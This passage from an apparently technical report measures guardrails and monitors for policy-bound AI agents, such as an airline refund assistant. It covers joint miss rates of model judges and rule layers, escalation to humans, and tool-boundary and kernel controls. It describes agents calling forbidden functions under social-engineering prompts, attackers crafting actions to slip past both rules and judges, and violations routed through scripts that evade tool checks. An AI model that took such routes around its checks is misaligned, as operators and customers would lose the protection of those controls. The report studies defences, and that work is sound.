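|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 0.1% | 84% |
| 2 | 91% | 0.6% | 61% |
| 3 | 92% | 13.1% | 7% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Platforms 2 and 3 differ by only two prompts out of 123 in what they catch, but at a realistic base rate, most of Platform 2's blocks would be correct and nearly all of Platform 3's would be mistakes.

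The output filters blocked at most two harmful replies on any platform. These counts are weak evidence of the filters' miss rates, because the underlying model often refused by itself, leaving the filter nothing to block. Researchers who test a whole application can easily credit the guard for the model's good behaviour.

The tests covered content safety and malicious prompts, not compliance with a business policy, so all three platforms would presumably have allowed a polite promise of a refund that the policy forbids.

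### Guards that take the operator's own policy

Newer guards accept a written policy as part of their input. Zhang and colleagues built SafePyramid to test this ability, with 1,000 conversations and 3,000 policies averaging about 20 rules each. The model being tested must name exactly the rules that a conversation violates.

At the lowest of three levels of difficulty, each rule stands alone, and some rules concern the topic of the conversation but do not apply to it. The middle level adds exceptions that waive a rule and conditions that tighten one, as in a refund policy with special terms for bereavement. At the highest level, Zhang and colleagues rewrite the whole policy in invented concepts, so that the model cannot rely on what it learned in training. They tested ten general-purpose language models and five guards that accept custom policies. The best of them, GPT-5.5, named the exact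 set in 54.0 percent of cases at the lowest level, 35.3 percent at the middle level and 12.9 percent at the highest.

A judge that finds two of three violated rules fails the test but would still have blocked the reply, so these figures are not error rates for blocking. The exact-match standard is also harsh on long policies. A judge that decided 20 rules independently, with 97 percent accuracy on each, would get all 20 right only 54 percent of the time (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54). So GPT-5.5 may be fairly reliable on single rules. The fall from 54 to 35 percent matters more for an airline, because it came from exceptions and conditions, and fare rules contain many of both.

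Such guards may also judge conversations without using the policy. *LPG* (2026), a paper that proposes its own guard, tested this by taking conversations that broke a rule, deleting only that rule from the policy, and running the guard again. A guard that uses the policy should then judge the conversation safe. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict to "safe" in 64 percent of cases, and in 82 percent when it reasoned step by step first. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained to apply custom policies, did so in only 36 percent.

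If the airline extended its refund window from 24 to 48 hours, a guard like this might well keep blocking refunds at hour 30. The benchmark score would not show this problem, because a guard can score well by recognising the kind of behaviour that policies usually forbid. An airline could run the deletion test on its own clauses with little effort before relying on such a guard.

Results from companies' own policies are rare. Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, built model judges from the design documents of two internal applications at a storage company, one for human resources and one for security operations. With GPT-4o as the judge, accuracy was 68 to 73 percent on 100 inputs and 100 outputs per application. Kholkar and Ahuja consider this useful for a first line of defence that blocks by default and sends unclear cases to people. But accuracy combines misses and false alarms.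 If the guard made both errors at the same rate, it would refuse roughly three in ten legitimate requests, which few customer-service departments would accept.

How the policy reaches the model also affects the two rates. *PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods with one language model, Phi-3, on 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts. Without any guard, the model gave harmful help on 22.0 percent of the unsafe prompts and refused 2.0 percent of the safe ones. Putting the policy in the prompt cut harmful help to zero but made the model refuse a third of the safe prompts. With a model judge, the rates were 6.0 percent for harmful help and 5.2 percent for wrongful refusals.

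In Chatterji and colleagues' own system, a language model estimates the probability of each relevant fact, such as "the request is harmful", and a logic program does the reasoning. The system allowed harmful help on 0.5 percent of unsafe prompts and refused 14.4 percent of safe ones. Chatterji and colleagues argue that harmful help is the more serious error and present this trade-off as a choice that favours safety. If 1 percent of prompts were unsafe, using their system instead of the judge would prevent 55 harmful answers per 100,000 prompts and add about 9,100 wrongful refusals.

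### A guard trained on tool calls

The closest test to the airline's tool calls comes from *AgentPolicyForge*, a paper by AWS researchers (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026). They generated policies for simulated business software and trained a guard to apply them. The policies belong to ten families, including time windows, limits on amounts, access only to one's own records, and approval by two people. Every violation in the test uses a tool that the agent is allowed to use, so the guard has to check the details of the call. A typical violation is a transfer that exceeds a $500 limit.

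The main test has 1,070 episodes, half of which contain a request that would break the policy. When the agent, Claude Sonnet 5, was not told the policy, it carried out a violating call in 98.5 percent of those episodes. With the policy in its prompt, the share fell to 14.8 percent. The trained guard let 8.2 percent through when it checked the calls of an agent that did not know the policy.

The guard reduced the number of episodes with violations by 44 percent relative to the policy prompt, from 79 to 44. On a smaller test with groups of scenarios that were not in the training data, the reduction was 40 percent, from 20 episodes to 12, though a difference of eight episodes could be due to chance. Telling the agent the rules had already removed far more violations than the guard did.

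The next table gives the main test's rates and translates them into 100,000 requests, of which 1 percent would break the policy.

| Check | Violating episodes that succeeded | Legitimate episodes refused | Violations that remain | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in the agent's prompt | 14.8% | 8.8% | 148 | 8,700 |
| GPT-6-luna as judge | 16.6% | 15.1% | 166 | 15,000 |
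| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 10.5% | 5.2% | 105 | 5,200 |
| Qwen3-14B before training | 19.6% | 3.6% | 196 | 3,500 |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 8.2% | 7.5% | 82 | 7,400 |

The trained guard has a lower attack success rate than the policy prompt and wrongly blocks fewer requests. Shang and colleagues note that the guard's attack success rate is 2.25 points lower than that of Claude Haiku 4.5, which had no special training, but its wrongful block rate is 2.25 points higher. In traffic, that means 22 fewer violations and about 2,200 more refused customers.

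Part of the remaining error comes from how the application handles calls that the guard flags but doesn't block. The guard chooses among five responses, from letting a call pass to blocking it, and in the main test only blocking stopped a call. The trained guard flagged 96.8 percent of the violating calls for verification, modification or blocking, so some of the violations that succeeded had been flagged. An airline that held flagged calls for a person to review would let fewer violations through, but it would also hold about one in 19 compliant calls.

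The labels are also somewhat uncertain. In a blind review of 100 test episodes, a reviewer agreed with 98 of the labels. That 2 percent disagreement is not small compared with the miss rate of 8 percent.

The most useful lesson for clause 1 comes from the study's design, in which all ten families are rules that a program can check. Shang and colleagues used such programs to confirm which calls broke the policy, but did not compare their guard with them. For rules like these, a line of code that compares two numbers is better than a model that misses 8 percent of violations. Shang and colleagues recommend using executable checks directly wherever complete ones exist, and their guard is for policies that nobody has yet turned into code.

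### Errors over many steps

So far each conversation has counted as one chance to fail. An agent takes many steps, and a violation at any of them counts. If each step carries a chance *p* of an uncaught violation, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one in *k* steps is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each step fails independently with probability *p* = 0.1 percent, the chance of at least one failure in 20 steps is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2 percent. Over 100 steps it is 9.5 percent. For a 20-step task to fail only 0.1 percent of the time, each step could fail only about once in 20,000 times.

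In practice, steps are not independent. A judge that misreads a customer's phrase at step 5 will probably misread it again at step 8, so failures cluster in the same conversations. This clustering can only lower the chance that a conversation contains at least one failure, which never exceeds the sum of the chances at each step, here 2 percent. The airline should count only the steps at which a violation is possible. In a conversation with 19 look-ups and one cancellation, clause 2 can be violated only at the cancellation.

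Designers may forget to count retries, like those of the agents that ToolGuard blocked, as additional steps. Each retry gives the check another chance to miss a violation, and a single miss is enough to break the policy.

False alarms accumulate in the same way and usually faster, since they are more common. A guard with a 2 percent false alarm rate per call blocks something in a third of compliant tasks with 20 calls. Shang and colleagues applied their guard to VIOLA, a collection of 114 recorded runs by teams of agents with about 15 calls per run. The guard blocked at least one call in 12 of the 18 runs without a violation. If the alarms were independent, a rate of about 7 percent per call would produce that result. The estimate is rough because it is based on only 18 runs, and the researchers had also used the test data to adapt their software. Still, a false alarm rate that looks acceptable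 per call can make a guard unusable for long tasks.

### How many clean trials a low rate needs

Suppose the airline tests its guard and finds no failures at all. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If each independent trial fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* trials in a row are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

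(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the failure rate were any higher, the chance of seeing at least one failure would have been more than 95 percent.

A bound of one in ten thousand therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, 600 times the number of airline tasks in τ²-bench. One failure among the 30,000 would raise the bound to about 1.6 in ten thousand, and the airline would need about 47,000 trials in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to one in ten thousand. In the PL-Guard comparison, zero harmful answers to 200 unsafe prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5 percent. PolicyGuard's perfect record on 24 refusal tasks is compatible with a failure rate of nearly 12 percent on tasks of the same kind.

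Repeating the same tasks does not solve this problem, because the extra runs add no new situations. *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reports observing no policy violations with either of two guards, which took an average of 1.33 and 4.80 seconds to review a task. The speeds can be read as reported, but the zero only shows that the violation rate is below about 3 divided by the number of independent trials, with 95% confidence.

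The airline can also run fewer trials by testing only on violations. With 300 clean trials on requests that should be blocked, it can bound the miss rate at 1 percent. If 1 percent of traffic violates the policy, the residual failure probability is at most one in ten thousand, a bound that took 30,000 trials on ordinary traffic. This assumes that the base rate really is 1 percent and that the 300 test violations resemble the ones customers and agents will produce, and the test doesn't establish either assumption.

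Error rates should also count every trial, including those in which the guard malfunctions, because otherwise they measure the guard only when it functions properly. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), a test of eight guard configurations on a written authorization policy, treats an unreadable answer as a block, records it as a separate kind of result and keeps it in every denominator.

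All of this applies to classifiers and model judges, but a deterministic rule always gives the same result for the same input, so repeating a test adds nothing. A few dozen well-chosen tests, such as a booking edited after purchase or a refund obtained through a cabin downgrade, would find more of the rule's faults than thousands of ordinary requests.

### Why a benchmark rate is a poor forecast

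Published benchmarks differ from an airline's live traffic, most visibly in the share of cases that violate policy, which matters if an airline uses their error rates because it has no test results of its own. POLY-GUARD and the AWS test both contain equal numbers of violating and compliant cases, which makes precision look far better than it will be in service. In the AWS test, 92 percent of the episodes that the trained guard blocked were violations. If only 1 percent of requests were violations, the same error rates would reduce that to 11 percent.

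Miss rates and false alarm rates do not depend on the base rate in this way, but they do depend on which violations and compliant cases the test contains. In the Unit 42 study, 95 of the 131 harmless prompts that Platform 3 blocked were mathematics questions. An airline would rarely receive such questions, so its false alarm rate might be much lower, while a tutoring company's would be much higher. Unit 42 chose its malicious prompts because each had already succeeded against a model in earlier tests, so the filters faced harder cases than average.

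Most of the violations in these tests are also deliberate, written by models to break a particular rule. At an airline with honest customers, the typical violation is a skipped confirmation or an exception that the assistant forgot, so error rates measured on fabricated evidence or oversized transfers do not apply there. Dishonest users who adapt to a filter raise its miss rate, as Kang, Chen and colleagues found for all five of the strong guards they tested this way.

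The measured rate depends on the grading method. Chatterji and colleagues graded the same saved answers once with a language model and once by matching typical refusal phrases. For the model judge, the rate of harmful help was 6.0 percent by one method and 38.5 percent by the other. They treat phrase matching, which is crude, only as a diagnostic, but they also call the language model's labels estimates, not ground truth. Unit 42's figures may be out of date, since the platforms have had more than a year to change their filters.

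So the airline has to measure the guard's error rates on its own traffic, for instance by running the guard in a mode that only logs. False alarms are easy to find, because an employee can read the conversations it flags. Misses are harder to find because they are among the conversations that passed. In the example at the start of this section, 97,120 conversations pass the guard each month, and 100 of them contain a violation. An auditor who reads 1,000 of these at random should expect to find about one, and has about a 36 percent chance of finding none.

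For clause 1, the airline can get a complete count of violations without sampling by searching its booking database for every refund it issued on a non-refundable fare more than 24 hours after purchase. It can do the same for clause 2 if the application stores a confirmation for each cancellation. No query can list the replies that misled a customer, so the miss rate for clause 3 will remain an estimate based on the conversations people have read.

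## Whether several checks fail together

If a guard misses one violation in ten, the airline can put another guard behind it. Suppose the new guard also misses one in ten, including one in ten of the violations that the old guard let through. The share that gets past both is then

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

With the earlier figures (100,000 conversations a month, 1,000 of them with a violation), the old guard alone lets 100 violations through and the pair lets 10 through. The pair would meet the limit of one violation in ten thousand conversations.

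This multiplication argument is the usual case for defense in depth, the use of several different controls so that one can stop what another misses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general form, in which the joint miss rate is the product of the separate miss rates, provided that the layers fail independently. Independence means that the new guard is as likely to miss a violation the old guard missed as it is to miss any other. Two guards with published miss rates of 10 percent could together let through anywhere from 100 violations, if they miss exactly the same ones, to none, if they never miss the same one. To find out how many get through, the airline has to run both guards on the same violations and count the ones that both miss.

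False alarms combine differently because either guard can block a conversation on its own. If each guard wrongly blocks 2 percent of compliant conversations and these errors are independent, the pair blocks 1 − 0.98², or 3.96 percent. The number of compliant conversations blocked each month rises from 1,980 to about 3,920. Overlap between the guards' errors reduces this number, and two guards that raise the same false alarms block no more compliant conversations than one.

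### Common causes

Engineers who build safety equipment use the term common-cause failure when one shared cause defeats several components. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, describes the effect on two protective barriers. Let *c* be the probability that a shared cause defeats both, and let *q*₁ and *q*₂ be the probabilities that each barrier fails for reasons of its own. The chance that both fail is then

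*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*₁*q*₂

If *q*₁ and *q*₂ are both 10 percent, a shared cause that occurs 2 percent of the time raises the chance that both barriers fail to about 3 percent, three times the figure for independent barriers. Cutting *q*₁ and *q*₂ to 5 percent only lowers that chance to about 2.2 percent, because better barriers don't remove the shared cause.

The airline's guards can fail together for several reasons. If a rule and a judge both read the booking time from the wrong field, both will allow the same forbidden refunds. If one language model translates the policy into rules and also judges the calls, it may misread a clause the same way both times. If two judges run on one cloud service and the application lets requests through when the service is down, a single outage disables both.

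Checks fail together most completely when they all lack the information needed to detect a violation. In the earlier example of 1,000 cancellations, 300 lacked the customer's consent, and nothing in the calls distinguished them from the rest. If two checks receive only the calls and let them pass, both will miss all 300, even if one is a line of code and the other a language model.

The collider paper's remedy for such overlap is to build protection channels that use different observables, technologies and signal paths. For clause 2, one check might use the record of a pressed "confirm" button and another the conversation.

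### Hard cases

Guards that share no data or parts can still fail together. To explain why, Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, uses the example of an emergency cooling system that has two pumps of the same type and needs only one to start. If one pump has failed, conditions are probably bad for that type of pump, so the other is more likely than usual to fail too. Eckhardt and Lee had shown in 1985 that the same reasoning applies to programs that different teams write from one specification. Some inputs are harder to handle than others, so a failure by one program suggests that the input was hard and that the other programs are more likely to fail on it too.

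The proof is short. Let θ be the probability that a guard of a given kind misses a particular violation. It is high for hard violations and low for easy ones. Suppose that two guards of this kind err independently on any given violation, so that both miss it with probability θ². Averaged over all violations, the joint miss rate is

E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

Multiplying the miss rates gives E[θ]². The joint miss rate is higher than this unless every violation is equally hard, which is the only case where the variance of θ is zero.

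For clause 3, suppose that 90 percent of misleading replies contain a false statement, and a judge misses 5 percent of these. The other 10 percent mislead by leaving something out, and a judge misses 55 percent of those. Each judge then misses 10 percent overall. If two such judges' misses are independent within each type of reply, both miss 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55², or 3.25 percent, of misleading replies. That is more than three times the 1 percent predicted by multiplying their overall miss rates.

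Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions built by deliberately different methods. A covariance then replaces the variance, and it can be negative if the cases that are hard for one method are easy for the other. Suppose the airline pairs its judge with a rule that holds back any reply about refunds that doesn't state the conditions of the customer's fare. If the rule misses 1 percent of the omissions and 11 percent of the false statements, its overall miss rate is 10 percent, the same as the judge's. But both miss only 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.01, or 0.55 percent, compared with 1 percent if they failed independently. Littlewood thinks a negative covariance is unlikely in practice. Even so, two different methods do better in the model than two versions of the same method, other things being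 equal.

Experiments on software support the concern that separately built checks can fail together. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of one program and found that several shared faults. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus have repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by coding agents and again found substantial common failure. An airline that has language models write its rules may face the same risk. Littlewood adds that engineers have very poor ways of estimating, from a system's design alone, how dependent its failures will be on one another.

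### Rules and judges on the same 560 actions

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, ran several checks on the same agent actions and counted how often they missed the same ones. The test set has 1,119 proposed actions. Some are harmless, and others would do things like destroy data or expose credentials. According to the labels, 560 should be blocked, 379 should be allowed and 180 deserve only a warning. Yang left the warning group out of the error counts.

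One check was a layer of 174 deterministic rules from *AgentTrust*, Yang's own system. Each rule searches the action's text for a pattern. The other four were model judges: GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. The judges received the action's type, tool, content and parameters, but not the conversation. Every check could return "allow", "warn", "block" or "review". A "review" result sends the action to a person, and the next table counts it as a catch.

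| Pair | Missed separately | Predicted joint misses | Observed joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

Multiplying miss rates to estimate how often two checks fail together works for the rules paired with a judge, but it gives far too low an estimate for the two judges. Haiku missed 59 actions, and Opus missed 29 of them, or 49 percent. An independent judge with Opus's miss rate would have missed about six.

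If these proportions held for the airline, adding a similar judge would cut the 100 violations that get past its current judge to about 50, and adding a rule layer would cut them to about 12. But Yang tested mostly technical commands, and nobody has made the same comparison on refund requests.

### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang turns the joint miss rate into a number of layers. If *n* independent layers each miss a share *g* of violations, they jointly miss *g*ⁿ. Setting this equal to the observed joint miss rate *P* and solving for *n* gives

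*n* = ln *P* / ln *g*

Real layers have different miss rates, so Yang uses their geometric mean for *g*, which for two layers is the square root of the product. Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of 560 actions, so *g* is 0.105, and *P* is 29/560, or 0.052. The result is

*n* = ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 = 2.96 / 2.25 ≈ 1.32

The two judges were therefore equivalent to about one and a third independent judges. The same calculation gives 2.06 for the rules and Opus.

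If two checks have equal miss rates and miss exactly the same actions, *n* is 1. If their miss rates differ, *n* stays above 1 even when the worse check misses everything the better one misses. A weak list of 50 patterns that missed 85.7 percent of the actions had a minimum *n* of more than 1.8 with any judge, so a value of 1.9 for such a pair would be almost no evidence of independence. Yang reports this minimum beside every value. For the main rule layer and the judges, it is only 1.01 to 1.17 when "review" counts as a miss.

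By that stricter measure, any two judges counted as 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules plus any one judge counted as 1.9 to 2.1. All four judges together counted as 1.65 layers, fewer than the rules plus any single judge.

Using judges from different companies added little independence. Two Claude models together amounted to between 1.22 and 1.32 independent layers, and GPT-5.5 paired with a Claude model amounted to between 1.34 and 1.44. Yang later tested a DeepSeek judge on two of the three collections of actions, and pairing it with the other judges gave between 1.26 and 1.34. An operator also may not know which models it is running. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 throughout, but Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches, and in 36 of those the only sign of the switch was the model name recorded with each call.

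Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, also found shared errors among models choosing the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Strong judges shared far fewer errors with small open models than with one another, but adding small models to the panel did not make it more accurate than these three judges alone, because the small models are wrong much more often.

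Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time. Kohli estimates that the panel is worth about two independent votes. That figure measures the information in the panel's votes, so it is not comparable with Yang's figure for layers, but both are well below the number of models.

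Part of the judges' overlap in errors must come from hard cases, as the model of Eckhardt and Lee predicts. Yang tried to measure how much by scoring each action's difficulty from the errors of the checks outside the pair. The share due to difficulty ranged from 32 to 62 percent, depending on which checks supplied the score and how Yang counted "review". Yang concludes that the data are not enough to determine the share.

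### What an added check catches

A check's own miss rate was a poor guide to what it adds. Yang took each of the four sets of three judges, listed the actions that all three missed, and counted how many of these an extra check caught. Across the four sets, the rule layer caught 86 and a fourth judge caught 22. These totals treat "review" as a miss and can count the same action in more than one set. The rule layer was no more accurate than the judges in general, but it caught more because it erred on different actions.

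Yang then added a pack of rules for cloud services. It cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 percent, but the number of additional catches stayed at 86. Nearly all the actions the new rules caught were in one collection, and all four judges had already caught every one of those. The weak list of 50 patterns, by contrast, caught nine actions that a set of three judges had missed.

An airline could easily waste effort in the same way. If its engineers add 50 phrases to a filter for false refund promises, the filter's test score will rise, but the judge behind it may already have been catching all of those phrases. The engineers would learn more by testing the new filter only on the replies that the judge has missed.

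Checks of different kinds may also raise false alarms on different harmless actions, so combining them can produce more false alarms than using one alone. On 246 harmless actions, the rules raised 17 false alarms, and each of the four main judges shared at most one of them. Adding the rules to any one of these judges would therefore add nearly all 17 to the judge's own false alarms.

### Where the advantage of rules shrinks

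Overall, the rule layer missed 13.4 percent of the actions it should have blocked, with large differences among the three collections. It missed about 6 percent in each of two collections, but Yang had tuned the rules on one of them and added missing rules after testing on the other. On the third, which covers areas such as cloud identity, databases and software supply chains, it missed 46 of 87, or 52.9 percent.

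Independent errors help little when a rule layer misses 52.9 percent of violations, because it still lets through about 53 of every 100 that the judge misses. Opus let through 49 percent of the actions that Haiku missed, even though the two models' errors overlapped heavily. A second judge is therefore about as useful as the rules in a domain that the rules don't cover. Yang withdrew a general claim that a rule-and-judge pair beats two judges, because the claim did not hold on this collection.

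The study detected no correlation between rule failures and judge failures, but this does not establish that rules and judges fail independently. Only seven of the 560 actions got past both the rules and Opus, so by Yang's interval the true joint miss rate for that pair could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 2.6 percent. Yang chose in advance a test of whether the association was small enough to ignore, and no rule-and-judge pair passed it. All four pairs passed a looser test, but Yang rejected that test because two judges whose errors clearly overlapped also passed it.

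The result was less favourable on 558 risky command-line snippets from another research team. The rules missed 431, and the three judges tested missed between 336 and 407 each. For the rule-and-judge pairs, the number of snippets both missed was about midway between the numbers expected under complete overlap and under independence.

None of these tests included an attacker who adapted to the checks. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them and include text meant to sway the judge. Because such an attacker looks for cases that both checks miss, a joint miss rate measured on a fixed set of actions does not predict how often the attacker will succeed. For an airline whose customers are mostly honest, this matters less than the gap in coverage.

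### Counting cases sent to a person

Five of Yang's conclusions reversed depending on whether "review" counted as a catch, and all five involved the GPT-5.5 judge. That judge escalated 47 of the 560 actions it should have blocked, while the rules escalated 3 and the other judges between 2 and 17.

| Result | "Review" counts as a catch | "Review" counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's own miss rate | 1.4%, the best of the judges | 9.8%, similar to the others |
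| Correlation of its misses with other judges' | 0.15 to 0.25 | At least 0.33 |
| Comparisons significantly favouring rules with a judge over two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Actions it adds to the three Claude judges | 21 | 13 |
| Equivalent layers when paired with a Claude judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

Counting escalations as catches made GPT-5.5 look better in every comparison. It appeared to be the most accurate judge and the one whose errors overlapped least with the others', because it had escalated its difficult cases for human review, which the experiment did not include.

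Which count is right depends on what happens after the escalation. If the application holds the refund until someone approves it, the miss rate depends on how often that person wrongly approves. Call this share *h*. Since 47 of 560 is 8.4 percent, GPT-5.5's miss rate with a reviewer behind it would be

1.4% + *h* × 8.4%

The rate is 1.4 percent with a perfect reviewer and 9.8 percent with one who approves everything. Yang had no data on reviewers and so reports both figures. With a reviewer who wrongly approves a quarter of the violations, the rate is 3.5 percent.

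For an airline, *h* will probably be higher than its staff's ordinary error rate. The judge escalates the cases it finds unclear, and many of them will be unclear to a person too, so the reviewer's errors may overlap with the judge's. Kaptein and colleagues worry that reviewers will approve cases under time pressure, which would raise *h* further. If the application merely notes the escalation and issues the refund anyway, *h* is 1.

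### Too few failures to count

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) also found that the failures of seven safeguards against attacks on a chat model were correlated. However, no pair's failures were measurably more alike than the failures in two runs of the same attack with no safeguard.

Joint failures are hard to measure for strong defenses because a safeguard that blocks everything in the test has no misses to correlate with those of other safeguards. Yang had this problem with the collection used to tune the rules, where no rule-and-judge pair missed the same action in any of 129 cases. The result gives only a lower bound on the number of equivalent layers.

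Suppose the airline has two guards that each miss 1 percent of violations. If their misses were independent, both guards would miss about one violation in 10,000. If they failed together ten times as often, a test with 560 violations would still have a 57 percent chance of showing no joint miss (0.999⁵⁶⁰). The airline would need several thousand distinct violations to tell the two cases apart reliably.

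Littlewood advises making only conservative assumptions in claims about safety-critical systems when nobody has measured the dependence between failures. If a violation gets through only when both guards miss it, the pair cannot miss more than the better guard misses alone. Without evidence about how much their misses overlap, the airline can claim only that the pair misses at most 1 percent of violations, the same as with one guard.

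## Where guardrails belong among other controls

A second guard adds little when it misses the same violations as the first. An airline can often do better by assigning each kind of violation to the control best able to stop it, and most of those controls are not guardrails.

| Control | Information it has | What it can stop | What happens when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Which agent is calling which function | Any use of a function the agent lacks | An agent with too many functions can misuse them |
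| Checks at the tool boundary | The call, plus any records and dialogue the application supplies | A forbidden call before it runs, or protected data before the model receives it | The airline's records change, sometimes irreversibly |
| Operating-system controls | Programs started, files opened, network connections made | Forbidden actions by any program the agent starts | The action goes through, by a route that other checks may not cover |
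| Training and instructions | Everything the model receives | Nothing with certainty, though violations become rarer | The model proposes a violation, which another control can still stop |
| Checks on text | A message, and sometimes the conversation | A message before the customer reads it | The customer reads it and may act on it |
| Human review | Whatever the reviewer has time to read | An action that the application holds | A violation goes through with a valid approval attached |
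| Logging and later correction | Everything the application recorded, for all customers | Nothing at the time, but the airline can repair some harm | Violations continue and nobody notices |

The last column helps decide which controls need a backup. If an instruction fails and the model proposes a forbidden cancellation, a check at the tool boundary can still block it. If that check also fails, the customer may lose her seat.

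### Asking the model and preventing the action

Baracaldo accepts writing the policy into the prompt because it may help the model plan well, but she objects to counting prompt instructions as enforcement and calls them "Pretty Please" enforcement. She suspects operators treat prompts as enforcement because they can easily write any policy into one, including policies that ordinary access control could enforce exactly.

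She compares the model to a donut whose hole stands for random errors and successful attacks. Training can shrink the hole, but instructions do not close it. Security engineers usually picture defense in depth as several slices of Swiss cheese whose holes don't line up. By her count, a well-trained model with a careful prompt is a single slice, so an airline that relies on it has no second control.

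Instructions can still prevent many violations, and stating the policy in the prompt removed most of them in the test by Shang and colleagues. But nobody can predict the effect for a given model. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) measured how much it varies, using 200 tasks written so that the most suitable function was one the agent had no authority to use. In one task, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer demanded an urgent $5,000 refund from a data analysis agent, and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the refund function.

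With no guidance, the three models he tested chose a forbidden function in 48.5 to 68.5 percent of the tasks. When the prompt listed the permitted functions and banned all others, the rate fell to 4.0 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, 11.5 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.0 percent for Qwen 2.5 7B. When software removed the forbidden functions from the list of functions before the model received it, the rate was zero for all three. This follows from the design, because the model is never offered a forbidden function and a second check refuses any function name it makes up.

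These rates overstate how often models break instructions in ordinary use. Every task contained a temptation, and the main test forced the model to call some function. All three models were small, and Uppala tried only one wording of the prompt. In another test, the requests were ordinary and the models could also decline to act. Llama completed more requests with the shortened function list than with the instruction (82.1 versus 77.9 percent), but Qwen completed fewer (48.6 versus 60.7 percent).

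*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends giving an agent only the tools that its current task requires. The airline can apply this to an assistant that only answers questions about baggage, which doesn't need a refund function. But the assistant that handles cancellations needs the cancellation function, and permission to call it applies whether or not the customer has confirmed.

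*The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026) tested a gate that refuses a risky call unless the platform has recorded a confirmation, and that ignores any text claiming the user agreed. Yin compared it with a strict warning in the prompt, using 30 malicious scenarios, each with 12 kinds of attack, and 20 legitimate ones. Neither defence let any attack succeed, but the agent with the warning completed none of the 20 legitimate actions, while the agent behind the gate completed all of them.

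The model behind the gate still proposed the malicious action in about half of the attacks, and those attacks failed only because the record was missing. The experiment is small, has a single author, and mostly used one model. The gate's perfect score was also close to guaranteed because the attacker could not write a record. Yin also cites a similar system in which 8.8 percent of attacks succeeded when 10 percent of the confirmations were forged.

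### Actions that go around the tool boundary

A check at the tool boundary covers only the agent's request, not what a program does after it starts. A coding agent's request to run a script may look harmless even though the script deletes a folder. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore moves the check into the operating system's kernel, which handles every file access, program start and network connection on the machine.

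Their rules can depend on earlier events, such as one that stops an agent from committing code unless the tests have passed since the last edit. The kernel labels files and programs and passes the labels on as data moves between them, so a script inherits the restrictions of the agent that started it. When a rule fires, the agent receives the reason and a suggested remedy. An agent can add rules for itself during a task but cannot weaken the ones loaded before it started.

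Zheng and colleagues examined the instruction files for coding agents in 64 popular software projects to find out which rules such a system could enforce. The files contained 1,361 policy statements. About 17 percent concerned only reasoning, communication or style, and 38 percent required reading the contents of a file. The remaining 607, or 45 percent, concerned events that the kernel can observe.

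The main experiment used 38 of those 607 rules. For each rule, a language model produced two compliant runs and three that broke the rule: one directly through a tool call, one through a script, and one through a file whose launch command looked harmless. Another model, Qwen3.6-27B, then continued each run for up to five steps. A violating run counted as a success if the agent returned to compliance, and a compliant run counted as a success if no control wrongly intervened.

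| Control | Violating runs brought back into compliance (of 114) | Compliant runs with a wrongful intervention (of 76) | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judging each tool call | 44 | 28 | 48.4% |
| Pattern rules on each tool call | 38 | 28 | 45.3% |
| Information-flow control on tool calls | 41 | 24 | 48.9% |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 1 | 53.7% |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 | 75.8% |

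Information-flow control, the third row, tracks which data influenced which call. All the systems did about equally well on direct violations. Most of ActPlane's advantage came from violations inside harmless-looking files, where the controls on tool calls caught almost none. The experiment was designed so that two thirds of the violating runs avoided the tool boundary, so the size of the advantage depends on how often real agents do this, which the experiment did not measure.

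The two versions of ActPlane in the table detected similar shares of violations, 75.4 percent without explanations and 77.2 percent with them. Explanations made a much larger difference to recovery. The agent returned to compliance in 97.7 percent of detected cases after an explained denial, compared with 31.4 percent after a bare one. The "correct outcomes" column therefore measures recovery as well as prevention. An airline that only wanted to prevent an action would care more about the detection rate.

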